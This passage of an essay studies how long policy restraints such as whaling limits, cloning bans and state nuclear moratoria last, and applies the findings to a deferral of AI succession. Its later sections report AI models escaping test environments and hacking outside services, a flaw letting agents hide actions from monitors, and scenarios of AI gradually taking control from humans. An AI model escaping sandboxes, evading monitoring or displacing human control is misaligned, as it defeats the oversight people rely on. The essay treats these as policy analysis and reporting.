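Evidence from places where the restraint does not apply could separate the explanations better. If the activity flourishes there, the restraint is holding back something of value. Whaling did not boom after Japan left the commission, and no one is known to have cloned a person while Russia had no ban.

People can also check the reasons for a restraint against what they have learned since it began. Safety concerns still justify the cloning bans, but scientific uncertainty no longer justifies zero catch limits for every whale stock. Someone could still defend those limits on animal welfare grounds, but that would be a new judgement.

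Another test is whether the same voters would adopt the rule today if they did not already have it, which resembles the neutral version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions. Supporters of the whaling moratorium fell well short of three-quarters of the votes in 2006 and 2018, so the commission could not have adopted it afresh in either year. The moratorium therefore survived for at least some years because it was the default. A 2024 resolution criticising commercial whaling won 76 percent, though by then Japan had no vote. Israeli legislators, by contrast, have in effect adopted the cloning ban again at every renewal, so cloning would probably have remained illegal there under almost any voting rule.

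A sharp rise in the value of the forbidden activity would be the most informative test of what keeps a restraint in force. The American ban on offshore leasing lapsed within months of the 2008 rise in oil prices, but it needed renewal every year. Nobody has seen a comparable shock under a restraint that continues by default. If oil prices made Antarctic drilling profitable and the mining ban survived, the three-quarters majority and 26 ratifications needed to lift it would explain much of its survival. If the ban fell quickly, low prices would seem to explain why it had lasted so long.

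On present evidence, low value is enough to explain why the restraint on cloning has lasted and why nobody has seriously tried to lift the ban on Antarctic mining. It only partly explains the whaling moratorium, which lasted through a period when its defenders were in a minority. But low value can also help a restraint become entrenched. While an activity is worth little, nobody has much reason to oppose a restraint on it, so campaigners have time to organise and governments have time to write the restraint into treaties. If the activity becomes valuable thirty years later, its supporters will face both organised opposition and existing treaties. Heritable editing may be the first of the four cases to test this, because researchers are making it more practical and investors have begun to fund it.

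### The six causes in the four cases

The table describes the restraints as they stand in 2026, and several marks are close calls. Most bans on cloning and heritable editing continue by default, but Israel's ban and the American budget rider lapse unless renewed. Antarctica's mining ban allows scientific research, and it is uncertain how much surveys can replace exploratory drilling. Some groups that want a moratorium on heritable editing exist mainly to develop treatments for patients' body cells, so they do not clearly count as its defenders.

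| Cause | Whaling | Antarctic mining | Human cloning | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority can block repeal | Present | Present | Present in most countries | Present in most countries |
| Conditions for lifting can grow | Present | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| The industry shrank or never formed | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| The reason shifted from uncertainty to principle | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
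| The restraint stopped the gathering of evidence, or skills were lost | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Unclear |
| Organisations exist to defend the restraint | Present | Present | Unclear | Unclear |

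## How long do such restraints last, in years?

The zero catch limits for whales have applied for four decades, and the ban on Antarctic mining has been in force since 1998. These cases are famous because they lasted, so averaging them with a few similar examples would not show how long such restraints usually last.

Counting the moratoria in force on a given day can greatly overstate how long moratoria typically last. Suppose governments adopt ten moratoria every year, nine of which last one year and one of which lasts forty. After forty years, anyone who counts those in force will find nine short ones and forty long ones. They might conclude that about four out of five moratoria last for decades, when nine out of ten end after a year.

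A second error makes restraints look shorter than they are, because an average that uses the current age of a moratorium still in force treats it as if it ended today. To avoid both errors, a researcher has to start from a list that includes failures and forgotten cases, and follow each one.

### What a narrow vote changes

*Persistence in Policy* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, tracks whether more than 800 American state policies were in place in the years after voters decided on them in referendums. The votes date from 1900 onward, and each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

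A regression discontinuity design compares proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. Policies that win easily are more popular than policies that lose badly, so they would probably last longer whatever the result of the vote. But a proposal that gets 50.5 percent has about as much support as one that gets 49.5 percent, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed the results. If the two groups differ decades later, the most likely reason is that one became law and the other did not.

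According to IRiSS, a social science institute at Stanford University, policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect after 20, 40 and 100 years than policies that narrowly failed. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed on a second or third attempt in the first few decades, and after that the gap closed very slowly.

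A policy's narrow defeat can last as long as a narrow victory. For example, Freitas-Groff notes that Oregon has an income tax and Washington does not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century ago.

He attributed this persistence to fading attention. Interest in a subject peaks around the vote and then falls, so few people try to reopen the question. He found no evidence that policies create their own support over time, which counts somewhat against the idea that restraints last because people come to believe in them. The attention explanation fits Israel's poorly attended hearings on cloning better than it fits whaling, where attention never faded.

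The pattern was similar across policy topics and in smaller samples of Congressional legislation and foreign referendums. It was weaker for policies likely to attract more interest after the vote. It was also weaker for taxes and other matters that legislators can adjust by degrees, because a diluted version of a failed proposal often passes later.

One reason not to apply the 40 points directly to moratoria is that most of the restraints in this history were not narrowly decided. Israel's Knesset passed its cloning ban unanimously and would surely have passed it a year later if the first attempt had failed, so the original vote made less difference than a close one would have. Freitas-Groff's simulations suggest that the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support.

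Treaties differ more from restraints decided by vote. No single electorate can repeal a treaty, which should make it last longer, but governments can leave, as Japan left the whaling convention. With technologies, an activity that was worth little at the time of the vote may also become valuable and draw public attention again. He found less persistence under those conditions, but he did not have enough votes on any one subject to estimate a separate figure for it.

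### Sixteen state laws on nuclear power

American state laws against new nuclear power plants make a better comparison because they restrain a technology and can all be listed. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts sixteen states that have adopted one since the 1970s. DSIRE's *Nuclear Energy Restrictions* (2026), from a database of state energy policies, lists ten still in place in April 2026, which matches the department's sixteen minus six repeals.

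Other counts differ because people disagree about what to include. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) lists fourteen states. Lovell's memo for Wisconsin legislators, *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), describes twenty, but some of these laws only limit which costs a utility can pass on to its customers.

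Many of the laws are conditional moratoria. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says that most were "structured as temporary safeguards rather than permanent bans". Lovell found eleven that barred new plants until there was some solution for spent fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. California, Connecticut, Illinois and Kentucky required only a federally approved disposal technology. West Virginia required a disposal site that had been operating for two years. Montana required proof that waste had no reasonable chance of escaping, even through an act of God.

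| State | Adopted | Main requirement | Outcome by late 2026 | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1973 | Safe, approved waste disposal | Repealed 2026 | 53 |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Legislature's approval | In force | 52 |
| Vermont | About 1975 | Legislature's approval | In force | 51 |
| California | 1976 | Approved waste technology | In force | 50 |
| Hawaii | 1978 | Two-thirds of both houses | In force | 48 |
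| Montana | About 1978 | Proof that waste is contained; voters' approval | Repealed 2021 | 43 |
| Connecticut | About 1979 | Approved waste technology | In force, with exceptions since 2022 | 47 |
| Oregon | 1980 | Licensed waste repository; voters' approval | In force | 46 |
| Maine | About 1980 | Working waste site; voters' approval | In force | 46 |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Working waste site; voters' approval | In force | 44 |
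| Wisconsin | About 1983 | Waste site with enough room; benefit to customers | Repealed 2016 | 33 |
| Kentucky | About 1984 | Approved waste technology | Repealed 2017 | 33 |
| New York | About 1986 | No new plants in part of Long Island | In force | 40 |
| Illinois | About 1987 | Approved waste technology, or legislature's approval | Repealed 2026 | 39 |
| Minnesota | 1994 | Outright ban | In force | 32 |
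| West Virginia | 1996 | Waste site open for two years; benefit to customers | Repealed 2022 | 26 |

Voters in Hawaii, Oregon and Massachusetts approved their states' nuclear restrictions directly, according to Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot*. Reports differ on the age of New Jersey's law. WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities* gives it as 40 years, while legislators quoted in Fox 5 New York's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants* counted 53.

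### The yearly rate of repeal

The sixteen laws have been in force for a combined 683 years, and states have repealed six of them. The repeal rate is about 0.9 percent a year (6 ÷ 683). This method counts the years that surviving laws have lasted so far and does not require knowing when they will end.

If the rate never changed, the share of laws left after *t* years would be e^(−0.0088*t*). The median life, the time until half the laws are gone, would be ln(2) ÷ 0.0088, or about 79 years.

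The six repealed laws lasted 38 years on average, so counting only those would give a much lower figure. The ten laws still in force have already lasted 46 years on average.

Small errors in the dates would not change the median much. If all eight approximate adoption dates were five years too early or five years too late, the median would still be between 74 and 84 years. If Connecticut's partial lifting in 2022 counted as a repeal, the median would be 67 years.

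The small number of repeals creates far more uncertainty. With six repeals, the usual 95 percent interval for the repeal rate gives a median life of about 36 to 215 years. Even that range assumes that states decide independently, but legislators watch what other states do.

### Forty-three years without a repeal, then six

The constant rate is also wrong about the timing. New Jersey adopted its rule in 1973, and no state fully repealed such a law until Wisconsin did in 2016. By then the sixteen laws had been in force for 551 years between them. At 0.9 percent a year there should have been about five repeals already, and the chance of seeing none was less than 1 percent. (Choosing 2016 as the dividing line, with hindsight, exaggerates the contrast a little.)

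Six of the sixteen laws in force at the end of 2015 were no longer in force eleven years later, though a common statistical method would have given them a median life of at least 127 years. When an event has never happened, statisticians often take three divided by the years observed as its highest plausible rate. At the end of 2015, none of the laws had ended in a combined 551 years, so that rate was 3 ÷ 551, or about 0.5 percent a year.

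| Period | Years in force, all laws | Repeals | Yearly rate | Implied median life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 2015 | 551 | 0 | 0 (at most about 0.5%) | At least 127 years |
| 2016 to 2026 | 132 | 6 | 4.5% | 15 years |
| Whole period | 683 | 6 | 0.9% | 79 years |

If the ten remaining laws disappear at the recent rate, half would be gone by about 2041, but at the rate for the whole period, half would still be in force in 2100.

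The laws survived until 2016 despite attempts to overturn them. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*, written while Wisconsin's law was still in force, describes a round of attempts that all failed. Wisconsin legislators were already studying the subject when Lovell wrote his memo, ten years before they repealed the law.

The states repealed these laws even though the United States still has no permanent site for nuclear waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate in 1987 and withdrew its funding in 2011 after years of local opposition. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, called the old requirement "an outdated standard that cannot be met", and the state's new law accepts safe storage that complies with federal rules.

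New power plants had become more valuable. Some of the earlier repeals came from states where coal was in decline. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021) reports that legislators wanted to cut carbon emissions and keep jobs in towns that were losing their coal plants. By 2026 the main argument was the price and supply of electricity. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) describes states run by Democrats turning to nuclear power as electricity demand surged and federal money for renewable energy dried up. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which has an interest in the argument, attributes the surge to artificial intelligence, manufacturing and electrification.

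Illinois' governor vetoed a repeal of the state's reactor ban in 2023 but agreed later that year to allow reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). The state lifted the rest of the ban at the start of 2026.

All six repealed laws were among the eleven with a waste condition. The numbers are too small to prove much, but there is a plausible explanation. In Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont, the legislature can approve a particular plant under the existing law, so a company that wants to build there does not need a repeal. Where a law required a waste solution that never came, the law stayed in force for decades, and repeal was often the only way to allow a new plant.

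More repeals may follow. In February 2026, the Massachusetts House voted to abolish the state's referendum requirement through one line in an energy bill of more than 100 pages, according to New England Public Media's *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (2026). An anti-nuclear campaigner on Cape Cod objected that the law protects the public and that there is still nowhere to put the waste. The repeal was still before legislators at the end of November (Healy, 2026, *Power moves and penny pinches*). In August, California's legislature ordered a study of partly lifting its ban. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, finds that lawmakers there are much less worried about spent fuel than about meeting their clean energy targets.

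While some states are lifting restrictions on nuclear power, others may keep or add them. A study for Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its restriction, according to Kaufman's *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reports that the chair of the New York state senate's energy committee plans to propose a new two-year moratorium.

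These laws had no expiry date, so they are a partial test of whether a restraint that continues by default survives when the forbidden activity becomes more valuable. Electricity became scarce more gradually than oil did in 2008, and six of the sixteen laws fell in eleven years. Legislatures could repeal most of them by an ordinary vote. If the price of whale meat or Antarctic oil rose, the bans on whaling and Antarctic drilling would be much harder to lift.

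### Gott's rule

The duration of a restraint can be estimated without a list of past cases. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its present age alone. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the moment of his visit.

Let *r* be the fraction of the Wall's total life that had passed when he saw it. If he visited at a random moment, *r* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it has a 50 percent chance of being between one quarter and three quarters. The remaining life is three times the age if *r* is one quarter, and one third of the age if *r* is three quarters. The Wall was 8 years old, so at 50 percent confidence it had between 2⅔ and 24 years left, and it fell 20 years later.

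For a 40-year-old moratorium, the same rule gives a remaining life of about 13 to 120 years, and the actual figure should fall outside that range half the time. At 95 percent confidence, the multipliers become 1/39 and 39, and the range widens to between one and 1,560 years.

The rule assumes that someone looks at the moratorium at a random moment, but people rarely do. They take an interest at anniversaries or during repeal debates, and a law facing repeal may be close to its end. They also hear more about restraints that have lasted, which is the selection problem again.

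The rule also leaves out anything else known about a ban. For the Antarctic mining ban, which is nearly 29 years old, it gives about a 40 percent chance of ending before 2048. Few people would accept that estimate, because changing the ban before then requires unanimous agreement.

Still, at the end of 2015, Gott's rule would have given a better forecast than the past rate of repeal. Applied to the ages of the sixteen nuclear laws at that point, it predicts about four endings in the next eleven years, and there were six. The past yearly rate was zero, which would have predicted none. Gott's rule never gives a rate of zero, because it always allows some chance that a law will end soon. This is one success on one group of related laws, and the rule might have done badly on a different group.

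### A range and a shape

The nuclear laws suggest that restraints which continue by default, but which a simple majority can repeal, last for decades. All sixteen lasted at least 26 years, and eleven of the thirteen that states adopted by 1986 reached forty. These figures do not show whether the typical life is closer to forty years or two hundred, but Freitas-Groff's data point towards the longer end. If nearly 80 percent of narrowly adopted policies are in place after a century, only about 0.2 percent are lost each year, though some of those in place may have lapsed and passed again. Restraints with a sunset clause or a set date for a decision are a different group, and several of them ended within three years.

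The pattern of repeals is clearer than the range of durations. None of the nuclear laws ended for four decades, and then several did in quick succession once states wanted more electricity. A single yearly rate is therefore misleading, because it averages a long period when repeal was very unlikely with a short one when it was fairly likely.

So nobody can use these figures to predict when the restraints on whaling or embryo editing will end. Whether a restraint ends soon depends on whether the activity becomes more valuable and how many votes it takes to lift the rule, and the restraint's age is a poor guide to either. Of the sixteen, the oldest (New Jersey's nuclear law) and the youngest (West Virginia's) are both no longer in force.

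## Would a deferral of AI succession last?

The American laws against new nuclear plants lasted while demand for reactors was weak, and states began to lift them once electricity became scarcer. By contrast, a deferral of AI succession would begin when advanced AI is already valuable, with large companies selling it and several of them racing to build the next version. The deferral might still last, depending partly on which step towards succession people agreed to put off.

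### Three things people could defer

They could stop building more capable AI. Companies would go on selling the systems they have but would not train stronger ones.

Companies could keep building AI while people kept the decisions that matter most, such as when to use an army, how to run a government, or how to design the next generation of AI.

Or they could rule out only the final step, in which AIs replace humans as the owners of most wealth or as most of the future population.

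A deferral of AI succession could stop AI development or ban only the last step, in which AI replaces humans. Lawmakers faced a similar choice over cloning, when they had to decide whether to ban making a cloned embryo or only transferring it to a uterus. Stopping AI development would require people to give up the most, because they would lose whatever stronger systems could do for them. It would make the later steps less likely but not impossible, since people could still give more authority to existing systems. A ban on replacement alone would require people to give up almost nothing today, but by the time anyone wanted to break it, AI systems might be running the police, courts and armies that would have to enforce it.

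A few restraints on the later steps already exist. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these has an end date, so they are more like the cloning bans than like moratoria. Nearly all proposals for a temporary halt concern building more capable AI.

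### The proposals and how they would end

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but none of the leading companies stopped. That autumn, people who all thought AI was dangerous debated a pause online. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), a review of the debate, calls the letter a watered-down compromise and reports that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for it. Most participants thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway.

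They also worried that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies could make one sudden jump when it ended instead of several small ones. This is known as a compute overhang.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Despite the word "prohibition", this is a conditional moratorium. Its conditions closely resemble those that scientists set for heritable genome editing in 2015, and it would be just as hard to tell when they had been met.

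Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has asked for less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argued that slowing down would greatly reduce the danger if it bought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Slowing down to study them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His plan has three steps:

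1. Companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that his plan would not halt training. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

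On the same day as the sequel, OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and people's abilities expanded. OpenAI suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Proposal | What would stop | Stated end | If governments adopted it and then did nothing |
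|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies could resume once the term ended |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | The halt would continue |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing, but progress would slow | An extra year or two | It depends on agreements nobody has written |
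| OpenAI, November 2026 | Developing AI beyond a set limit | The limit rises with confidence in safety | The limit would stay where it was |

A limit based on a measurement would leave less to argue about than a condition such as scientific consensus, as a temperature threshold would in a halt on climate engineering. But OpenAI also wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and people could dispute what counts as adequate for a long time.

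None of these end conditions concerns whether succession would be good. Scientists might agree that superintelligence was safe and controllable, and voters might support building it, even if no one had decided whether AI systems should one day replace humanity.

### Barnett's two kinds of moratorium

Matthew Barnett, an opponent of long pauses who took part in the 2023 debate, made the fullest argument that an AI halt could become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes technology moratoria that governments or scientists soon lift from those that governments later write into law as indefinite bans. His examples of the first kind are the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding and a partial American halt on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of the second are the 1958 halt on nuclear tests, which he says the 1963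 treaty made law, and the restraints on human cloning and heritable genome editing.

The second group doesn't fit the history well. The 1958 halt had collapsed before the treaty, and most bans on cloning and heritable editing were open-ended from the start. Better examples would have been Antarctic mining, California's five-year cloning moratorium and Germany's three-month reactor shutdown, which he mentions elsewhere in the essay.

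His two groups also leave out restraints that lasted for decades and then ended, such as the American ban on offshore leasing and the six repealed nuclear laws. A restraint can last without a new law, as the whaling limits have. Gain-of-function research belongs in both groups, since its first pause ended and its second led to a funding ban.

Barnett gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end. He defines advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. He sets no date by which the restrictions would begin.

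The estimate therefore includes temporary pauses that become permanent, laws that are open-ended from the start, and regulation so strict that it amounts to a ban, as he thinks happened with American nuclear power. It does not give the chance that a six-month pause would become permanent. When a reader took him to mean that this was very likely, he replied that he thought it only "somewhat plausible".

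He gives several reasons why a pause might continue. AI systems could hide their intentions even under close examination, so he doubts that companies could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps centuries. The longer a pause lasted, the larger the jump in capability would be when it ended, so governments might keep postponing its end. People who cared little about catastrophe might also defend the pause to protect their jobs or avoid change.

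Barnett also argues that a halt would be extremely hard to maintain without a world government and constant surveillance. Any country that broke the halt could become enormously rich, and he points out that governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, which offer much smaller gains. Training would also keep getting cheaper. The price of computing has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban raised chip prices elevenfold, the old price would return after about 3.5 halvings (log₂ 11), or seven to ten years.

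Better training methods would shorten that period. He cites an estimate that, in computer vision, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, the effect of the higher chip price on the cost of training would disappear in about two years.

One reader objected to this calculation, arguing that chips improve quickly because selling them is so profitable, so a ban that made them eleven times as expensive would also slow their improvement. That is a good reason to think seven to ten years is too short an estimate of the effect of hardware alone. But researchers can improve training methods with little equipment, so a ban on chips would slow those improvements less.

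### Replies from the 2023 debate

David Manheim, who had proposed a moratorium leading to lasting regulation, later said Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He was not convinced that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. The whaling moratorium survived a 2006 vote to declare it unnecessary, but that vote passed by a majority of one, and Manheim may have meant much wider agreement.

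Alexander expected any pause to be temporary, because ordinary laptops would eventually be powerful enough to train advanced AI and voters would not accept controls on their laptops. He thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, since the usual problem with global treaties is that governments do not sign them or the treaties do not work. A forecasting tool at the time predicted that AI would transform the world around 2040. Even when he assumed drastic limits on computing power, the latest date he could get from it was 2070. A thirty-year delay without a fixed end would still count as a long halt in Barnett's estimate, so Alexander and Barnett disagree less than they appear to.

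Other readers doubted that a long halt would need a police state. One imagined learning that AI had hardly advanced between 2030 and 2230, and guessed that strong norms and close monitoring of specialised chips would have been enough. This is possible if advanced AI continues to need equipment that governments can track, but Alexander and Barnett doubt that it will.

### What could keep a halt in force

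Some causes that kept older restraints in place might be stronger for AI. Whale biologists could finish a formula for safe catches, but the corresponding test for AI may become harder to pass as the technology improves. OpenAI wants the conditions for crossing its first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model's behaviour, and says more capable models have become harder to monitor.

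The compute overhang could have a similar effect. A long halt in nuclear testing makes restarting harder, but chips would keep improving during a halt in AI training, so restarting would become easier and more dangerous. A government that had halted AI for ten years out of fear would then have more reason to fear lifting the halt.

The grounds for opposition could also shift from uncertainty to principle, as they did with whaling. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in building superintelligence, wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than do so in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. That objection concerns who should be in charge, so better safety tests would not necessarily answer it. Opposition in principle would probably form faster against replacing humans than against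 building better software, which many people use, because few people want to be replaced.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against pausing in the 2023 debate, predicted that when to lift a pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. If she is right, new evidence might change few votes.

A halt might also cut off evidence, depending on its design. Alexander notes that safety research works better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on, and Amodei now calls current models an almost endless source of insight. If a halt stopped only the training of new models, researchers could still study existing ones and might learn a great deal, but they could not be sure that the results applied to stronger systems.

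### What could break it

The best-established difference between AI and the older cases is its commercial value. Whaling and Antarctic mining were worth little, but investors put $81.3 billion into Anthropic in the largest stock market listing in history in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). AI may also save lives. Amodei hopes that it will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether or not he is right, seriously ill people and their families could become a much larger lobby against a halt than the few couples who might benefit from editing embryos.

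A rich industry cannot always prevent a ban. Germany closed all its nuclear power plants despite the objections of the power companies, but it could replace the electricity from other sources. A country that stopped developing AI while its rivals continued would have no obvious way to offset the military advantage they might gain.

Rivals threaten an AI halt more than they threatened most of the older restraints. Norway's whaling did not force any other country to start whaling, but the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 led the United States to resume testing. AI is probably closer to the nuclear case, because a large lead could change the balance of power for everyone. A voting rule that let a minority block repeal would have little effect if one powerful government left the agreement and trained a stronger system.

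On Amodei's figures, one country could gain little time by pausing alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his November estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Alexander describes a surgical pause, in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and waits for slightly less time than its lead. On Amodei's figures, American companies could wait just under a year at most, less than the "extra year or two" he wants. This helps explain why he wants both an agreement with China and continued controls on chip exports, which might lengthen the lead.

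AI would also be harder to inspect than a mine or a factory ship. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly proposed monitoring high-performance chips and denying them to countries that refused to join. Belrose expected laboratories in countries with a pause to evade it by renting computers in countries without one. Monitoring can fail even inside a company. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

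### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

Companies stopped some training of their own AI models in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August.

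In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days by the company's count, which the Tribune quotes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

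| Pause | What stopped | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August | Training to prepare models for release | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI, announced August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Over |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January | In force |

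Anthropic has delayed a new model's pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and protect it from theft. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives January as the earliest start date. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued.

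The OpenAI pauses were short mainly because the company that imposed them also set the conditions, judged whether it had met them and wanted to resume. The biologists of 1974 were in a similar position, but their halt covered every laboratory, so nobody fell behind by obeying it. OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost" and said it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Four pauses in five months show that companies can stop for weeks, but they are poor evidence about a halt lasting years, which no company has tried.

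Companies can also withdraw their promises to pause. Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Its November delay shows that a company may still pause without such a pledge, but Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to remove the rule. Amodei now argues that only legislation would make all the companies comply.

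### Control could pass while the rule holds

A deferral could also remain formally in force while AI systems gradually took over the decisions it was meant to reserve for humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how this might happen without a hostile AI or a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and his colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, who can leave or strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep them content. Writers and film-makers are mostly human, and they need audiences. If AI systems did the work, generated the state's revenue and made most of the culture, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. People would still vote, but their votes might matter less if officials depended on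 AI systems for information and on AI companies for revenue.

Each change could look reasonable when it happened. A firm that kept human managers might lose to one that replaced them, and a government that refused AI advice might make worse decisions. The changes could also reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich from AI could pay for lobbying to weaken the rules on it. Kulveit and his colleagues think the process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

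A law that reserved important decisions for humans would not necessarily prevent AI systems from making them in practice. An official could approve thousands of an AI system's recommendations each week without understanding any of them and still comply with the law. Whaling continued under exemptions for decades, but the International Whaling Commission could at least count the whales killed, whereas nobody keeps a comparable count of decisions that people have only formally made.

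AI research may be where this happens first. Amodei says that current models cannot yet create their successors without human involvement and understanding, but that they may soon be able to. A METR study published in November 2026 found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, UNN reports. Anthropic has responded by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. This is a small deferral of handing over power, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

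Critics reply that people would see the change coming. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, people could ask them for warnings and for help protecting their interests. Voters could tax the companies that profited. Retired people have considerable political power in many countries, so being needed as a worker cannot be the only source of influence.

Barnett made a related point about rogue AI systems in 2023. He argued that people with little power mostly survive among much stronger ones because legal systems settle disputes without violence, and that nobody should assume those legal systems would collapse. A reader answered that the powerless survive because some powerful people care about them or would gain little by harming them. The reader thought that once robots ran the whole economy, keeping humans alive would be an unnecessary expense.

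The critics are right that the process is not automatic and that obedient AI would make it easier to resist. But they assume people would act together on the warnings. A worker may know that automation weakens workers as a group and still be unable to stop it alone, and governments in a race may feel just as unable to stop automating their armies. The argument is more convincing as a description of pressures than as a prediction of extinction, and so far nobody has shown how strong those pressures are compared with ordinary politics.

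### What would make each outcome more likely

A halt would be most likely to collapse if it depended on one company or one country, had a short fixed term or needed regular renewal. Cheaper training would weaken it even if every government that had joined complied. A dramatic medical success in a country that had not joined would also weaken it, because patients elsewhere would want the same treatment. The halt might also collapse quickly, without the long quiet period the nuclear laws had, because companies and governments would want to resume from the first day.

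A deferral would need nearly the opposite conditions to become a lasting prohibition. The United States and China would both have to join, and inspectors would have to be able to track the chips. The rule would have to continue by default, and lifting it would have to require a large majority or a condition as vague as scientific consensus. A disaster much worse than the Hugging Face attack might persuade governments to accept such terms. A restraint on replacing humans could become lasting more easily than one on building AI, since nobody has yet invested in replacing humans and most people would probably oppose replacement on principle.

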